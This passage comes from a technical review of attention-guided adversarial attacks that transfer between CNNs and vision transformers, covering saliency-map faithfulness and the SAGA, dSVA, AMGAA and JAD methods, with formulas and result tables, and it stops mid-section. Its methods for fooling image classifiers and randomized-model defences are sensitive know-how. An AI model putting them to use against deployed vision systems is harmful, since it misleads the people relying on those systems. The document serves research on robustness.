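With a cut-off of 0.6, each map keeps three cells and they share only the one at the top centre, so the overlap is 1/5, or 0.2, which is no better than the roughly 0.2 expected if regions of the same sizes were placed at random. With a cut-off of 0.3, $C$ keeps five cells and $V$ keeps the same five plus one more, so the overlap is 5/6, or 0.83, about twice the 0.43 expected by chance.

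Correlating the two maps requires no cut-off, but regions where both have low values raise the correlation. Here it is 0.27 over the whole grid and −0.71 over the top two rows, so the positive value comes entirely from the bottom row, where both maps are close to zero.

A researcher can mask the region that one network's map highlights and measure how much accuracy a second network loses. This tests the second network's behaviour rather than comparing the two networks' maps. The result depends on the size of the masked region, what fills it, and how robust the second network is to missing regions in general.

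### Evidence that the regions differ

*Enhancing Adversarial Transferability via Component-Wise Transformation* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) presents Grad-CAM heat maps from four CNNs and two transformers. On a photograph of a snake, ResNet-18's map highlights the belly, while Swin's highlights the head and tail. The researchers suggest that attacks transfer better when the perturbation covers the regions of interest of all the models. They show a few examples and do not measure how much the regions overlap, so the snake may not be typical.

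Differences between saliency maps can also come from the methods used to draw them rather than from the networks. *How Well Do Vision Transformers (VTs) Transfer To The Non-Natural Image Domain?* (2022) reports that transformers focused on different parts of artworks than the CNN ConvNeXt did, and more often on the centre. But it used Grad-CAM for some networks and attention rollout for DeiT, and these methods can produce different maps even for the same network.

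Zou and colleagues have stronger evidence from a masking experiment published in November 2025. They used Grad-CAM to find the area that ResNet-18 attended to in each of 1,000 random ImageNet images, then replaced increasing amounts of it with random noise. Accuracy fell by up to 30% for CNNs but stayed within 10% of its original level for ViTs. They conclude that the areas a CNN neglects are probably the ones a ViT focuses on, which is the premise of their attack, NAMEA.

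On the masked images, the attention maps unexpectedly overlapped heavily both within and between the families. With the area they had relied on most now masked, the CNNs may have used the one the ViTs were already using. The overlap could also have risen just by chance, because less of the image was left to attend to.

### Tolerance of missing patches

A simpler explanation for the masking result is that ViTs cope better with damage to any part of an image. In *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021) blacked out patches at random, without using an attention map. With half of each image removed, ResNet-50 classified 0.1% of ImageNet images correctly, while DeiT-S, a transformer of about the same size, classified 70% correctly. The transformers also did better when the researchers used a self-supervised ViT to locate and remove the foreground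 or the background.

*Saccade Mechanisms for Image Classification, Object Detection and Tracking* (2022) reports that random masking reduced the accuracy of a pretrained ResNet-18, the same CNN as in the NAMEA experiment, faster than that of a pretrained ViT. Zou and colleagues' result could therefore arise even if both families relied on the same regions. Masking random areas of the same size would help to separate the explanations, as would masking the ViT's preferred area to see whether this harms the ViT more than the CNN.

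Black patches are an unusual kind of damage, and ResNet-50 is an old network. In *Hardwiring ViT Patch Selectivity into CNNs using Patch Mixing*, Lee, Bargal and colleagues (2023) instead inserted patches from other photographs and compared Swin with ConvNeXt, a modern CNN of similar size and accuracy. ConvNeXt still lost more accuracy. After training on images with such patches mixed in, ConvNeXt became about as tolerant of them as a Swin trained without them, so a CNN can evidently learn this tolerance without self-attention. The same training hardly changed Swin, which suggests that Swin was already tolerant.

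The type of normalization, the step that rescales activations inside a network, also affects this tolerance. In *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022) divided each image into a 7-by-7 grid and searched for the smallest sets of patches that kept at least 90% of a network's original confidence. They then removed patches from these sets one at a time and counted the reduced sets that still kept at least half the confidence. They found about 300 per image for ResNet-50, 2,400 for DeiT-S and 7,300 for Swin-T. In a modified Swin-T, replacing layer normalization, which most transformers use, with batch normalization, which is usual in CNNs, cut the number from about 4,300 to 940.

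The search also found about seven sets of regions per image that were each sufficient for ResNet-50's decision, and about nine each for DeiT-S and Swin-T. A single heat map can therefore miss regions that would support the same decision, and two networks with different maps may each be able to use the regions highlighted in the other's map.

### Testing one network's map on another

Jiang and colleagues also made the largest of these comparisons between CNNs and transformers, on 5,000 ImageNet images. They made a map for one network with iGOS++, which searches for the regions that most affect the network's confidence. They then restored the pixels of a blurred image in the map's order and recorded a second network's confidence throughout. The table shows the average confidence, scaled so that 0 corresponds to the fully blurred image and 1 to the original.

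| Network tested | VGG-19's map | ResNet-50's map | Swin-T's map | DeiT-S's map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 0.944 | 0.863 | 0.715 | 0.699 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.880 | 0.926 | 0.767 | 0.758 |
| Swin-T | 0.824 | 0.818 | 0.943 | 0.788 |
| DeiT-S | 0.853 | 0.854 | 0.848 | 1.008 |

(A score can exceed 1 because a network is sometimes more confident about part of an image than about all of it.)

Comparisons along a row are the fairest, since a network that tolerates missing parts will score well with almost any map. ResNet-50's map worked as well as Swin-T's when tested on DeiT-S, and better than DeiT-S's when tested on Swin-T. But the CNNs did clearly worse with a transformer's map than with another CNN's. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the older CNNs use fewer features, most of which newer networks also use.

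That asymmetry is encouraging for attacks from a CNN to a ViT, because the CNN's map seems to highlight regions that are useful to the ViT. The ViT's training also matters. ResNet-50 scored 0.844 with the map of a DeiT-S trained with a CNN teacher, compared with 0.758 with the map of the ordinary DeiT-S.

The reverse procedure, deleting the highlighted pixels first, is closer to Zou and colleagues' experiment. With a uniform fill instead of a blur, DeiT-S's confidence averaged 0.217 over the whole deletion when pixels were deleted in the order set by ResNet-50's map. It averaged 0.195 with Swin-T's map and 0.138 with DeiT-S's own map. These values are low for a network that still classified 70% of images correctly after losing half their patches at random. Confidence can fall well before the label changes, so these results and the random-removal result are not directly comparable, but the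 contrast suggests that ResNet-50's map highlights regions that DeiT-S needs.

### Shared objects, different parts

One attack, which distils the attention of a CNN and a ViT into a single map, assumes that some regions are sensitive for both families. This is plausible if both attend mainly to the object. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of each Grad-CAM map fell within the exact outline of the object in 1,000 ImageNet images. The share was 58% for ResNet-50, 56% for ViT-B/16 and 51% for Swin-B, although the objects covered only 18% of the image on average. Based on these averages, a pixel on the object received about six times as much weight as one in the background for ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16.

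Both families could score this well while relying on different parts of the object. In the snake photograph, the belly, head and tail all count as the snake. A low cut-off would probably mark most of the animal on both maps, and a high one would mark separate parts, as in the 3-by-3 example. So the families can rely on the same regions at one scale and different regions at another. The evidence better supports an attack that needs only the object's rough location than one that needs the exact area a ViT relies on.

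The choice of map matters a great deal for ViTs. Nishankar and colleagues found that attention rollout on ViT-B/16 was nearly flat. Its highest point fell inside the object's bounding box 64% of the time, compared with 61% for a random point and 93% for Grad-CAM. A difference between a CNN's Grad-CAM map and a ViT's rollout map could therefore come from the methods rather than the networks. Grad-CAM was also less stable on ViT-B/16 than on ResNet-50, as small changes to the image altered the map far more on average. An attack makes such changes at every step, so a map computed on the clean image may soon be out of date.

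### Whether a map marks the sensitive pixels

Even a map that fits the object perfectly may be a poor guide to where a perturbation will work. Researchers call a map faithful if the regions it scores highly really do have more influence on the network's output. Wu, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations*, tested this by sorting an image's pixels into ten equal groups by their score on the map. They replaced one group at a time with the image's average colour and recorded the drop in confidence. If $s_i$ is the total map score of group $i$, with the groups in descending order, the faithfulness coefficient is

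$$F=\frac{\sum_{i<j} r_{ij}\,(s_i-s_j)}{\sum_{i<j}(s_i-s_j)},$$

where $r_{ij}$ is $+1$ if replacing group $i$ lowers confidence at least as much as replacing group $j$, and $-1$ otherwise. Suppose three groups have scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and replacing them lowers confidence by 0.2, 0.3 and 0.05. The map puts the first two in the wrong order, which costs 0.3, and gets the other two pairs right, which earns 0.5 and 0.2. The coefficient is 0.4. A random map scores zero on average.

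Across three ViTs on ImageNet, Grad-CAM scored 0.11, last-layer attention 0.18 and rollout 0.25. Weighting last-layer attention by its gradients raised the score to 0.38, and combining gradient-weighted attention from all layers raised it to 0.46. The maps most common in the attack literature are therefore only slightly better than random for ViTs. Wu and colleagues also warn that random maps score as highly as some leading methods on several older tests.

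Smaller studies outside ImageNet also found rollout more faithful than Grad-CAM. In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, deleting the pixels each method ranked highest on a small ViT gave scores of 0.221 for rollout and 0.492 for Grad-CAM, compared with 0.480 for random deletion (lower is better). *TransUNet-GradCAM* (2025) found a small advantage for rollout in a hybrid CNN-transformer that outlines foot ulcers, although Grad-CAM's maps matched the wounds better. However, *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) notes that rollout has no theoretical justification.

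Nishankar and colleagues ran a finer test that changed 224 pixels at a time, or about 0.4% of the image. For all 13 mapping methods and all eight networks, the average correlation between the map scores and the change in output was close to zero (−0.07 to 0.09). They ran only 20 trials per image and limit their conclusion to the settings they used. Still, the result gives no reason to think that maps which roughly locate an object can also rank small groups of pixels by their effect on the output.

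All of these tests replace pixels outright, whereas an attack at the usual budget changes each value by at most 16/255. How much such small changes can raise the target model's loss depends mainly on the size of its gradient at those pixels. A dog's face may provide so much evidence for "dog" that faint changes to it have little effect, even though removing it would change the label. A perfectly faithful map would then highlight the face, but an attacker might do better by changing other regions. A more direct test would confine perturbations with the same budget to regions of equal size, chosen for high map scores, for low map scores or at random, and compare how often each fools a ViT.

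Awad and colleagues report that MIG, an attack based on an explanation method called integrated gradients, transfers between CNNs and ViTs where plain PGD does not. They credit implementation invariance, the property that two networks computing the same function get the same explanation. But ordinary gradients also have this property, and a CNN and a ViT do not compute the same function. Integrated gradients also multiply the averaged gradient by the pixel value, but pixel values are never negative, so this cannot change the sign that MIG follows at each step. MIG's advantage over PGD therefore more likely comes from averaging gradients and adding momentum than from concentrating on important regions.

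## Losses that use attention maps to steer or disrupt

Attention maps locate an object fairly well, but they are a poor guide to which of its pixels an attacker should change. Attackers have nevertheless built maps into their objectives in three different ways, all of which go by the name "attention-guided". An attack can try to change the map, so that the model's attention moves off the object. It can use the map as a set of weights, so that disturbing a feature counts for more where attention is high. Or it can use the map as a mask and perturb only the attended patches. In simplified form, with $H$ for the map, $F$ for the network's features, $M$ for a mask of zeros and ones and $\odot$ for entry-by-entry multiplication, these are

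$$\text{change the map:}\quad \max_{x'}\; J(x',y)+\lambda\,\|H(x')-H(x)\|^2,$$

$$\text{weight by the map:}\quad \max_{x'}\; \|H(x)\odot(F(x')-F(x))\|^2,$$

$$\text{mask with the map:}\quad x'=x+M\odot\delta .$$

Only the mask limits which pixels change. With the other two, the attack may alter background pixels if they influence the map or the features on the object. (Some attacks use maps to find neglected areas, as Zou and colleagues do with Grad-CAM, and others skip the gradients of the attention layers.)

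### The attention attacks of 2020

The first attention-guided transfer attacks predate the vision transformer. Wu, Su and colleagues (2020), in *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Samples via Attention*, wanted to stop perturbations from overfitting the surrogate. Their idea was to corrupt the features that matter most to the surrogate's decision, because other architectures probably use them too. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) gives the objective as

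$$\max_{\delta}\; J(x+\delta,y)+\lambda\sum_k\big\|H_k^{y}(x+\delta)-H_k^{y}(x)\big\|^2 ,$$

where $H_k^y$ is the Grad-CAM map of layer $k$ for the correct class and $\lambda$ is the guidance weight. Grad-CAM already weights each feature map by its effect on the class score, so this attack weights features as well as changing the map.

Increases and decreases in the map count equally towards the attention term. If the map's value on the object is 4, a rise to 6 counts as much as a fall to 2, so the classification loss has to push the image towards a wrong label. Wu, Su and colleagues report that the attack beat earlier methods on ImageNet classifiers, on the surrogate and on other networks.

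Chen, He and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Adversarial Attack on Attention and the Resulting Dataset DAmageNet*, started from the observation that the heat maps of VGG19, Inception v3 and DenseNet-121 look alike. Their Attack on Attention uses a method called SGLRP, which traces a class's score back through the layers to the pixels. Let $h(x',y)$ be the resulting map for the correct class and $h(x',r)$ the map for the class with the second-highest probability. They tried minimizing four losses:

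$$L_{\text{suppress}}=\|h(x',y)\|_1,\qquad L_{\text{distract}}=-\left\|\frac{h(x',y)}{\max h(x',y)}-\frac{h(x,y)}{\max h(x,y)}\right\|_1,$$

$$L_{\text{boundary}}=\|h(x',y)\|_1-\|h(x',r)\|_1,\qquad L_{\log}=\log\|h(x',y)\|_1-\log\|h(x',r)\|_1 .$$

Only the distract loss depends on where the attention falls, because it rescales both maps before comparing them. The others depend on a map's total magnitude, regardless of where its high values are. The final attack adds the usual cross-entropy term to $L_{\log}$.

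The table shows the average transfer rate from ResNet-50 to seven other CNNs, with a budget of 25.5/255.

| Loss | Average transfer rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy (PGD) | 44.1 |
| Suppress | 48.3 |
| Distract | 48.2 |
| Boundary | 37.8 |
| Logarithmic boundary | 54.1 |
| Logarithmic boundary and cross-entropy | 57.4 |

Moving the attention elsewhere raised the rate by about four percentage points. The rates for the boundary losses differ by 16 points, even though these losses use the same two maps. Chen and colleagues suggest that the logarithm helps because map values vary a lot between models. The logarithm also changes the balance between the classes. If the correct class's map adds up to 10 and the rival's to 2, it multiplies their gradients by 1/10 and 1/2, so raising the rival's map counts five times as much as lowering the correct class's. Much of the gain may therefore come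 from this change in balance.

A loss on the size of a map can also be close to a loss on the class score. Take Grad-CAM on the last convolutional layer of a ResNet, which averages each feature map over its $Z$ positions and then applies one linear layer with weights $w_k^c$ and bias $b^c$. The Grad-CAM weight is then the constant $\alpha_k^c=w_k^c/Z$, and before the ReLU the map's entries add up to

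$$\sum_{i,j}\sum_k \frac{w_k^c}{Z}A_{ij}^k=s^c-b^c .$$

Shrinking this map is nearly the same as lowering the score for the class. This doesn't carry over exactly to SGLRP, which is a different method, but a good control would still rebalance the two classes' scores in the same way without using a map. Chen and colleagues' closest test was the CW attack, which uses the plain difference between scores. It averaged 44.5%, about the same as PGD.

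They then combined their attack with the brightness-scaling method SI and perturbed all 50,000 ImageNet validation images using VGG19. On the resulting dataset, DAmageNet, 13 ordinary networks had error rates above 85% and five adversarially trained ones had error rates above 70%. These rates include images that the networks already misclassified, so for a network with a clean error of 25%, an error rate of 85% corresponds to a transfer rate of 80%.

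Some of the researchers behind the Grad-CAM attack later designed an attack that keeps the weighting but drops the map distance. In *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Neuron Attribution-Based Attacks*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2022) estimate how much each unit in a middle layer contributes to the output by multiplying its change in activation between a black image and the photograph by its average gradient along the path between the two images. The attack then weakens units that support the correct label and strengthens those that oppose it. Its images, made using Inception v3, fooled Inception v4 85.0% of the time, compared with 61.3% for an attack that distorts all features without weighting them.

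That is a large gain, although the two attacks also use different objectives. Zhang and colleagues, like Chen and colleagues, tested only CNNs, so neither study provides evidence about transfer to a ViT.

### The Self-Attention Gradient Attack

In 2021, Mahmood and colleagues used a ViT's attention weights to attack a defence that randomly picks either a ViT-L/16 or a BiT to classify each image. On ImageNet, the momentum attack on the ViT always fools the ViT but fools the BiT only 26.3% of the time, so its average success rate against the defence is about 63%.

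An attacker with full access to both networks can combine their gradients. The Self-Attention Gradient Attack, or SAGA, repeats the step

$$x_{t+1}=x_t+\eta\,\operatorname{sign}\Big(\sum_{k}a_k\nabla_x J_k(x_t)+\sum_{v}a_v\,\phi_v\odot\nabla_x J_v(x_t)\Big),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The first sum runs over the CNNs and the second over the ViTs. The numbers $a_k$ and $a_v$ set how much each network counts. The remaining factor, $\phi_v$, is the ViT's attention rollout multiplied by the image itself:

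$$\phi_v=\Big(\prod_{l}\Big[\sum_{h}\big(0.5\,W_{l,h}+0.5\,I\big)\Big]\Big)\odot x .$$

Here $W_{l,h}$ is the attention matrix of head $h$ in layer $l$. (The formula sums over heads, whereas the accompanying text describes an average. The difference is a constant factor that $a_v$ can absorb.)

With pixel values between 0 and 1, $\phi_v$ is never negative. Like Season's mask, it cannot change the sign of a gradient entry, so it would have almost no effect in an attack on a single ViT. It matters in SAGA only where the two networks' gradients have opposite signs. Suppose that at each of two pixels the CNN's gradient is 2 and the ViT's is −3, and that both networks have a weight of 0.5. If $\phi_v$ is 0.8 at the first pixel, the total is $1-1.2=-0.2$, so the pixel moves in the direction of the ViT's gradient. If $\phi_v$ is 0.2 at the second, the total is $1-0.3=0.7$, so the pixel moves in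 the direction of the CNN's. Where the signs conflict, the map therefore favours the ViT's gradient at attended pixels and the CNN's elsewhere. Multiplying by $x$ also gives the ViT less influence over dark pixels, for no obvious reason.

Averaged over the two networks, SAGA's success rates against the defence were 74.0% on CIFAR-10, 84.4% on CIFAR-100 and 91.8% on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, SAGA fooled the ViT 72.7% of the time and the BiT 75.3%, so the share of images that fooled both could be from 48.0% to 72.7%. The transfer results imply that a momentum attack on the ViT alone would average about 69% on CIFAR-10, only five points less than SAGA. SAGA's advantage is much larger on ImageNet, where attacks on the ViT transfer less well to the BiT.

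Mahmood and colleagues also compared SAGA with a basic attack that adds up the gradients without the network weights or the attention map. SAGA did better, but this comparison can't show how much the map contributed. Their appendix gives results with the map in place and different network weights, here as average success rates in percent:

| Dataset | Equal weights, with map | Tuned weights, with map |
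|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 52.5 | 74.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.7 | 84.4 |
| ImageNet | 71.5 | 87.3 |

(The ImageNet figure in the appendix is lower than the 91.8% in the main text, and the paper does not explain the difference.)

Tuning the weights added between 11 and 22 points. With equal weights on CIFAR-10, SAGA fooled the BiT 99.9% of the time but the ViT only 5.1% of the time, even though it used the attention map. The tuned weights were 0.9998 for the ViT and 0.0002 for the BiT. When a ResNet-164 replaced the BiT, the best weights were 0.01 for the ViT and 0.99 for the ResNet, so the weights probably compensate for differences in gradient size. No experiment tested the attack with tuned weights and no map. SAGA uses the gradients of every network it attacks, so its results do not show whether rollout would help a perturbation transfer to a network that the attacker can't access.

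The defence worked much better when the attacker had no access to the gradients. Mahmood and colleagues tested it with RayS, an attack that uses only the predicted labels and up to 10,000 queries per image. Compared with single models, the mixed defence raised accuracy under attack by 66.5 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 73 on CIFAR-100 and 32.1 on ImageNet. Some of this benefit may come from choosing a network at random, because the same image can then receive different labels on different queries. That would hinder RayS even if the networks shared many weaknesses.

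In a second test, the attacker had all the CIFAR-10 training images, labelled them by querying the defence and trained a substitute ViT on those labels. Adversarial examples made on the substitute left the defence with 57% accuracy, 26.2 points higher than a single model's. The attack's success rate was therefore 43%, compared with 74.0% for SAGA. The defence reduced accuracy on clean images only slightly, to an average of 98.2% on CIFAR-10 and 85.4% on ImageNet.

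### Attention weights in a generator's loss

SAGA optimizes each perturbation separately. Other attacks use many images to train a generator, a network that then produces a perturbation in a single pass. An attention term in the generator's loss affects these attacks only through training. An early attack with such a term is the Attentive-Diversity Attack of 2022. According to *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks*, it trains its generator to increase the distance between the attention maps of the clean and perturbed images.

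Wu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features*, use attention as a set of weights instead. Their attack, dSVA, has two ViT-B/16 surrogates that learned without labels. DINO learned to produce matching outputs for different views of an image, and MAE learned to fill in hidden patches. (Another line of work, by contrast, distils the attention of a CNN and a ViT into one map.) For each surrogate, the generator minimizes

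$$L=\cos\big(F(x)\odot\gamma S,\;F(x')\odot\gamma S\big).$$

The features $F$ are the keys of DINO and the queries of MAE in the second-to-last layer. The map $S$ is the clean image's class-token attention in the same layer, and $\gamma=100$ is a scaling factor. The final version of dSVA weights the DINO and MAE losses equally.

The effect of $S$ is easy to see with two patches whose clean features are both 1 and whose attention weights are 0.8 and 0.2. If the perturbation turns the first patch's feature into −1, the cosine similarity falls from 1 to

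$$\frac{-0.8^2+0.2^2}{0.8^2+0.2^2}\approx-0.88 .$$

Reversing the second patch's feature instead lowers it only to 0.88. Without the map, either change would lower it to 0. Disturbing the attended patch therefore helps the generator far more, but the generator can change pixels anywhere in the image to do so.

Multiplying both vectors in a cosine similarity by the same positive number leaves the similarity unchanged, so $\gamma$ should have no effect beyond rounding error. $S$ would also have no effect if the attack computed a separate cosine for each patch. The map can influence training only if the cosine compares features across patches.

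Wu, Tan and colleagues tested dSVA with a budget of 10/255 on six CNNs and five transformers. Several of the transformers, including MaxViT, Visformer and LeViT, also contain convolutions. The table gives average success rates in percent. CDA is an earlier generative attack that uses a classifier's outputs but no attention map, while ATT optimizes each image separately.

| Attack and surrogate | Six CNNs | Five transformers |
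|---|---|---|
| CDA, DenseNet-169 | 85.9 | 41.0 |
| CDA, supervised ViT-B/16 | 84.7 | 63.6 |
| ATT, supervised ViT-B/16 | 51.7 | 53.0 |
| dSVA, DINO only | 78.8 | 45.9 |
| dSVA, MAE only | 83.4 | 48.1 |
| dSVA, DINO and MAE | 91.7 | 63.6 |

With both surrogates, dSVA fooled the CNNs 91.7% of the time, so its perturbations transfer very well from ViTs to CNNs. On transformers, its average matched that of CDA with a supervised ViT, so a generator can evidently reach this level without an attention term. CDA's success on transformers rose by more than 22 points when a ViT replaced DenseNet-169 as the surrogate, which suggests that the choice of surrogate matters a great deal.

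Unlike the SAGA experiments, the dSVA ablation removes only the attention map. The map consistently improved transfer when DINO or MAE was the only surrogate. It reduced transfer with a supervised ViT, and sometimes reduced it slightly with DINO and MAE together, particularly on targets that the attack already fooled often. Wu, Tan and colleagues think the supervised ViT's maps are too noisy to guide the generator, which fits Caron and colleagues' earlier finding that such maps show objects less clearly. Combining DINO and MAE raised the average success rate by 13.7 points over using either one alone, so the combination probably strengthened the final attack more than the map did.

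### A generator with an attention mask

*AMGAA* (Ou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct attempt to concentrate a perturbation on attended patches. Its attack is targeted and uses ViT-B/16 as the surrogate, with a perturbation budget of 16/255. The inputs are the image to be perturbed and an image from the class the attacker wants the target model to predict.

AMGAA uses attention at several stages. It first adds features from the target-class image to those of the source image, giving more weight to patches that receive a lot of attention in the target-class image. It then ranks the source patches by the total attention they receive from all patches,

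$$s_i=\sum_j A_{ji},$$

and keeps the 16 highest of 196, an area equal to a 64-by-64-pixel square. The features at these patches, weighted again by the source image's attention, are the input to the generator. The generator's loss is

$$L=L_{\text{adv}}+\lambda_1\sum_i\big(\hat A_{x'}(i)-\hat A_{t}(i)\big)^2+\lambda_2 L_{\text{tv}} .$$

The first term moves the features of the adversarial example towards those of the target-class image. The second term does the same for the normalized attention weights $\hat A$, so $\lambda_1$ is the guidance weight. The last term penalizes differences between neighbouring pixels, which makes the result smoother.

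Ou and colleagues describe the perturbation as concentrated on important patches, but their equations apply the mask to the generator's input. The generator then produces a perturbation for the whole image, and nothing in the equations sets it to zero outside the chosen patches. They also describe the 2020 attack by Wu, Su and colleagues as confining perturbations to high-attention regions, although that attack's objective contains no such restriction.

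Ou and colleagues include the surrogate, ViT-B/16, in their averages. The next table excludes it and separates the two transformers (Swin-B and RVT) from the three CNNs (DenseNet-121, VGG-19 and ResNet-50). CGNC is an earlier generator that uses a text description of the target class. All figures are targeted success rates in percent.

| Test | Attack | Transformers | CNNs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, one generator per target class | CGNC | 40.3 | 17.1 |
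| | AMGAA | 48.1 | 23.9 |
| CIFAR-10, one generator for all classes | CGNC | 34.0 | 14.8 |
| | AMGAA | 42.1 | 20.1 |
| ImageNet, target classes not used in training | CGNC | 8.8 | 10.1 |
| | AMGAA | 22.5 | 13.3 |

AMGAA did better in every test. Its advantage was similar on transformers and CNNs when the generator had trained on the target classes. On new classes, its advantage was about 14 points on transformers and only 3 on CNNs.

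AMGAA's lowest success rate on CIFAR-10, 11.8% on ResNet-50, may not reflect targeted transfer. Ou and colleagues made nine versions of each image, one aimed at each wrong class. If a target model gave all nine versions the same wrong label, one of the nine attacks would count as a success, for a rate of 11.1%. Momentum normally improves transfer, but in the ImageNet baselines the momentum attack transferred less well than PGD to all five target models, so the settings may have put it at a disadvantage.

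The CIFAR-10 ablation tests each use of attention separately. The complete method averaged 39.0%, including the surrogate. Choosing 16 patches at random lowered the average to 34.6%, removing the attention weights from the feature mixing lowered it to 35.4%, and removing the attention loss lowered it to 36.1%. Removing the smoothness loss, which involves no attention map, lowered it to 34.9%, a larger drop than from removing the attention loss.

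The random-patch test comes closest to testing location directly. However, the attack still multiplied the features of randomly chosen patches by their lower attention values, so unless Ou and colleagues rescaled the weights, the generator also received a weaker input, which could explain part of the 4.4-point drop. Keeping 64 patches instead of 16 raised the average slightly, to 39.9%, so a tighter selection did not help either. All these averages include the surrogate, ViT-B/16, so a drop could come partly from weaker attacks on that model, with little change in transfer to CNNs.

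## Joint attention distillation from a CNN and a ViT

AMGAA and dSVA take their attention maps only from ViTs, so their results don't show whether it helps to target image regions that matter to both CNNs and ViTs. In *Latent Danger Zone*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced joint attention distillation (JAD), an attack that targets such regions. Distillation means training one network to reproduce something that another network computes. JAD merges the attention maps of VGG-16 and ViT-B into a single map and uses it to train a generator.

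JAD extends CDMA, an attack that Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Boosting Black-box Attack to Deep Neural Networks with Conditional Diffusion Models*. CDMA trains a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, on pairs of clean images and adversarial examples. The trained model can turn a new image into an adversarial example without computing gradients. JAD adds a second source network, the attention losses and a compressed space for the diffusion.

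### Fusing the two maps

JAD uses Grad-CAM maps from several layers of VGG-16 and class-token attention, averaged over the heads, from ViT-B. It scales each map to between 0 and 1, enlarges it to a common size and averages the maps across each network's layers, giving later layers more weight. Layer $i$ of $L$ gets the weight $i/(1+2+\dots+L)$, so in a 12-layer ViT the last layer counts for about 15% and the first for about 1%.

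If $\tilde A^{\text{cnn}}$ and $\tilde A^{\text{vit}}$ are the resulting maps, and $s_{\text{cnn}}$ and $s_{\text{vit}}$ are their average values over the image, then the joint map is

$$A^T=\frac{s_{\text{cnn}}\,\tilde A^{\text{cnn}}+s_{\text{vit}}\,\tilde A^{\text{vit}}}{s_{\text{cnn}}+s_{\text{vit}}}.$$

This weighting tends to favour the more diffuse map, although Li and colleagues write that it emphasizes the more discriminative one for each image. Suppose one map has a value of 1 on 10 of 100 cells and 0 elsewhere, while the other has a value of 1 on 40 cells. Their averages are 0.1 and 0.4, so their weights are 0.2 and 0.8. In a proof, the researchers refer to a weighting by Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squared values) instead of the average, which would give weights of one third and two thirds and still favour the broader map. The rule could therefore give a noisy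 ViT map a lot of influence, and in the dSVA experiments the map of an ordinary supervised ViT made transfer worse.

A weighted sum also doesn't single out regions that score high on both maps. With equal weights, a cell that scores 0.9 on one map and 0.1 on the other gets 0.5, the same as a cell that scores 0.5 on both. Multiplying the scores would separate the two cells, giving 0.09 and 0.25. The sum ranks the first cell above one that scores 0.4 on both maps, whereas the product ranks it below.

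In Li and colleagues' example, a photograph of a dog, VGG-16's map covers a small part of the face, while the joint map covers a broader region that includes the eyes, the ears and the outline of the face. They present this as an improvement. But the region two maps share can't be larger than the region either one highlights, so the joint map behaves more like a union than an intersection.

The formal hypothesis is that the loss gradients of a CNN and a ViT have a non-empty intersection. If this means that some pixels affect both networks, it is almost certainly true, because nearly every pixel has some effect on both. Transfer also depends on whether the gradients' signs agree, which attention maps can't show.

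### What the generator learns

JAD's generator works on latents, the smaller grids of numbers that an encoder $E$ compresses images into. A decoder $D$ turns a latent back into an image. Li and colleagues used the momentum attack on VGG-16 and ViT-B to make adversarial examples, then encoded them. They trained a U-Net, a network that shrinks its input and restores it to full size, to remove random noise from the encoded examples. They started from the pretrained image generator Stable Diffusion, so training took much less computation than for CDMA. JAD uses 50 diffusion steps, compared with CDMA's 2,000.

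At step $t$, training mixes the adversarial latent $z^{\text{adv}}=E(x^{\text{adv}})$ with Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$, and the network produces an estimate $\hat\varepsilon$ of that noise:

$$z_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,z^{\text{adv}}+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon,\qquad \mathcal L_{\text{denoise}}=\mathbb E\,\|\hat\varepsilon(z_t,t)-\varepsilon\|_2^2 .$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls as $t$ rises, so later steps contain more noise. With $\bar\alpha_t=0.64$, the mixture is $0.8\,z^{\text{adv}}+0.6\,\varepsilon$. If the network estimates the noise perfectly, subtracting $0.6\,\hat\varepsilon$ and dividing by 0.8 recovers $z^{\text{adv}}$.

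The clean latent does not appear in the loss, and the calculation above ends at the adversarial latent, so the generator learns what adversarial latents look like. This is more useful to an attacker than learning to move adversarial latents back towards clean ones, which is how Li and colleagues describe the training. CDMA also gives its network the clean image as a second input, so that the output corresponds to that image. JAD's equations have no such input, although Li and colleagues call its generator conditional.

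The momentum attack changes pixels all over the image. On its own, the denoising loss therefore teaches the generator to reproduce perturbations that cover the whole image, and any preference for attended regions has to come from the other terms of the objective:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{total}}=\mathcal L_{\text{denoise}}+\lambda_{\text{attn}}\mathcal L_{\text{attn}}+\lambda_{\text{pert}}\mathcal L_{\text{pert}}+\lambda_{\text{reg}}\mathcal L_{\text{reg}} .$$

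### The cosine loss

The first attention term compares the joint map with $A^G$, the map from the last self-attention layer of the U-Net:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{attn}}=1-\frac{\sum_i A^G_i A^T_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i (A^G_i)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (A^T_i)^2}}.$$

The sums run over all positions $i$ in the maps. As intended, the loss reaches zero only when the two maps are proportional, but it penalizes some mismatches only weakly. For a three-cell joint map $A^T=(0.5,0.3,0.2)$, a generator that attends only to the first cell has a loss of 0.19, while one that attends equally to all three has a loss of 0.06. A nearly flat map can therefore have a low loss when the joint map is diffuse, which the fusion rule encourages.

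The loss controls where the U-Net gathers information, not where it places the perturbation. In a photo of a dog on grass, a self-attention layer could take most of its input from the dog's face and use it to change the grass.

### The perturbation-overlap loss

The second term is supposed to put the perturbation itself where the joint map is high. It starts from a map of $|\hat\varepsilon-\varepsilon|$, the error in the noise estimate at each position. With this map scaled to sum to one and written $\tilde M$, and the joint map scaled in the same way and written $\tilde A$, the loss is

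$$\mathcal L_{\text{pert}}=1-\sum_{i}\tilde M_i\,\tilde A_i .$$

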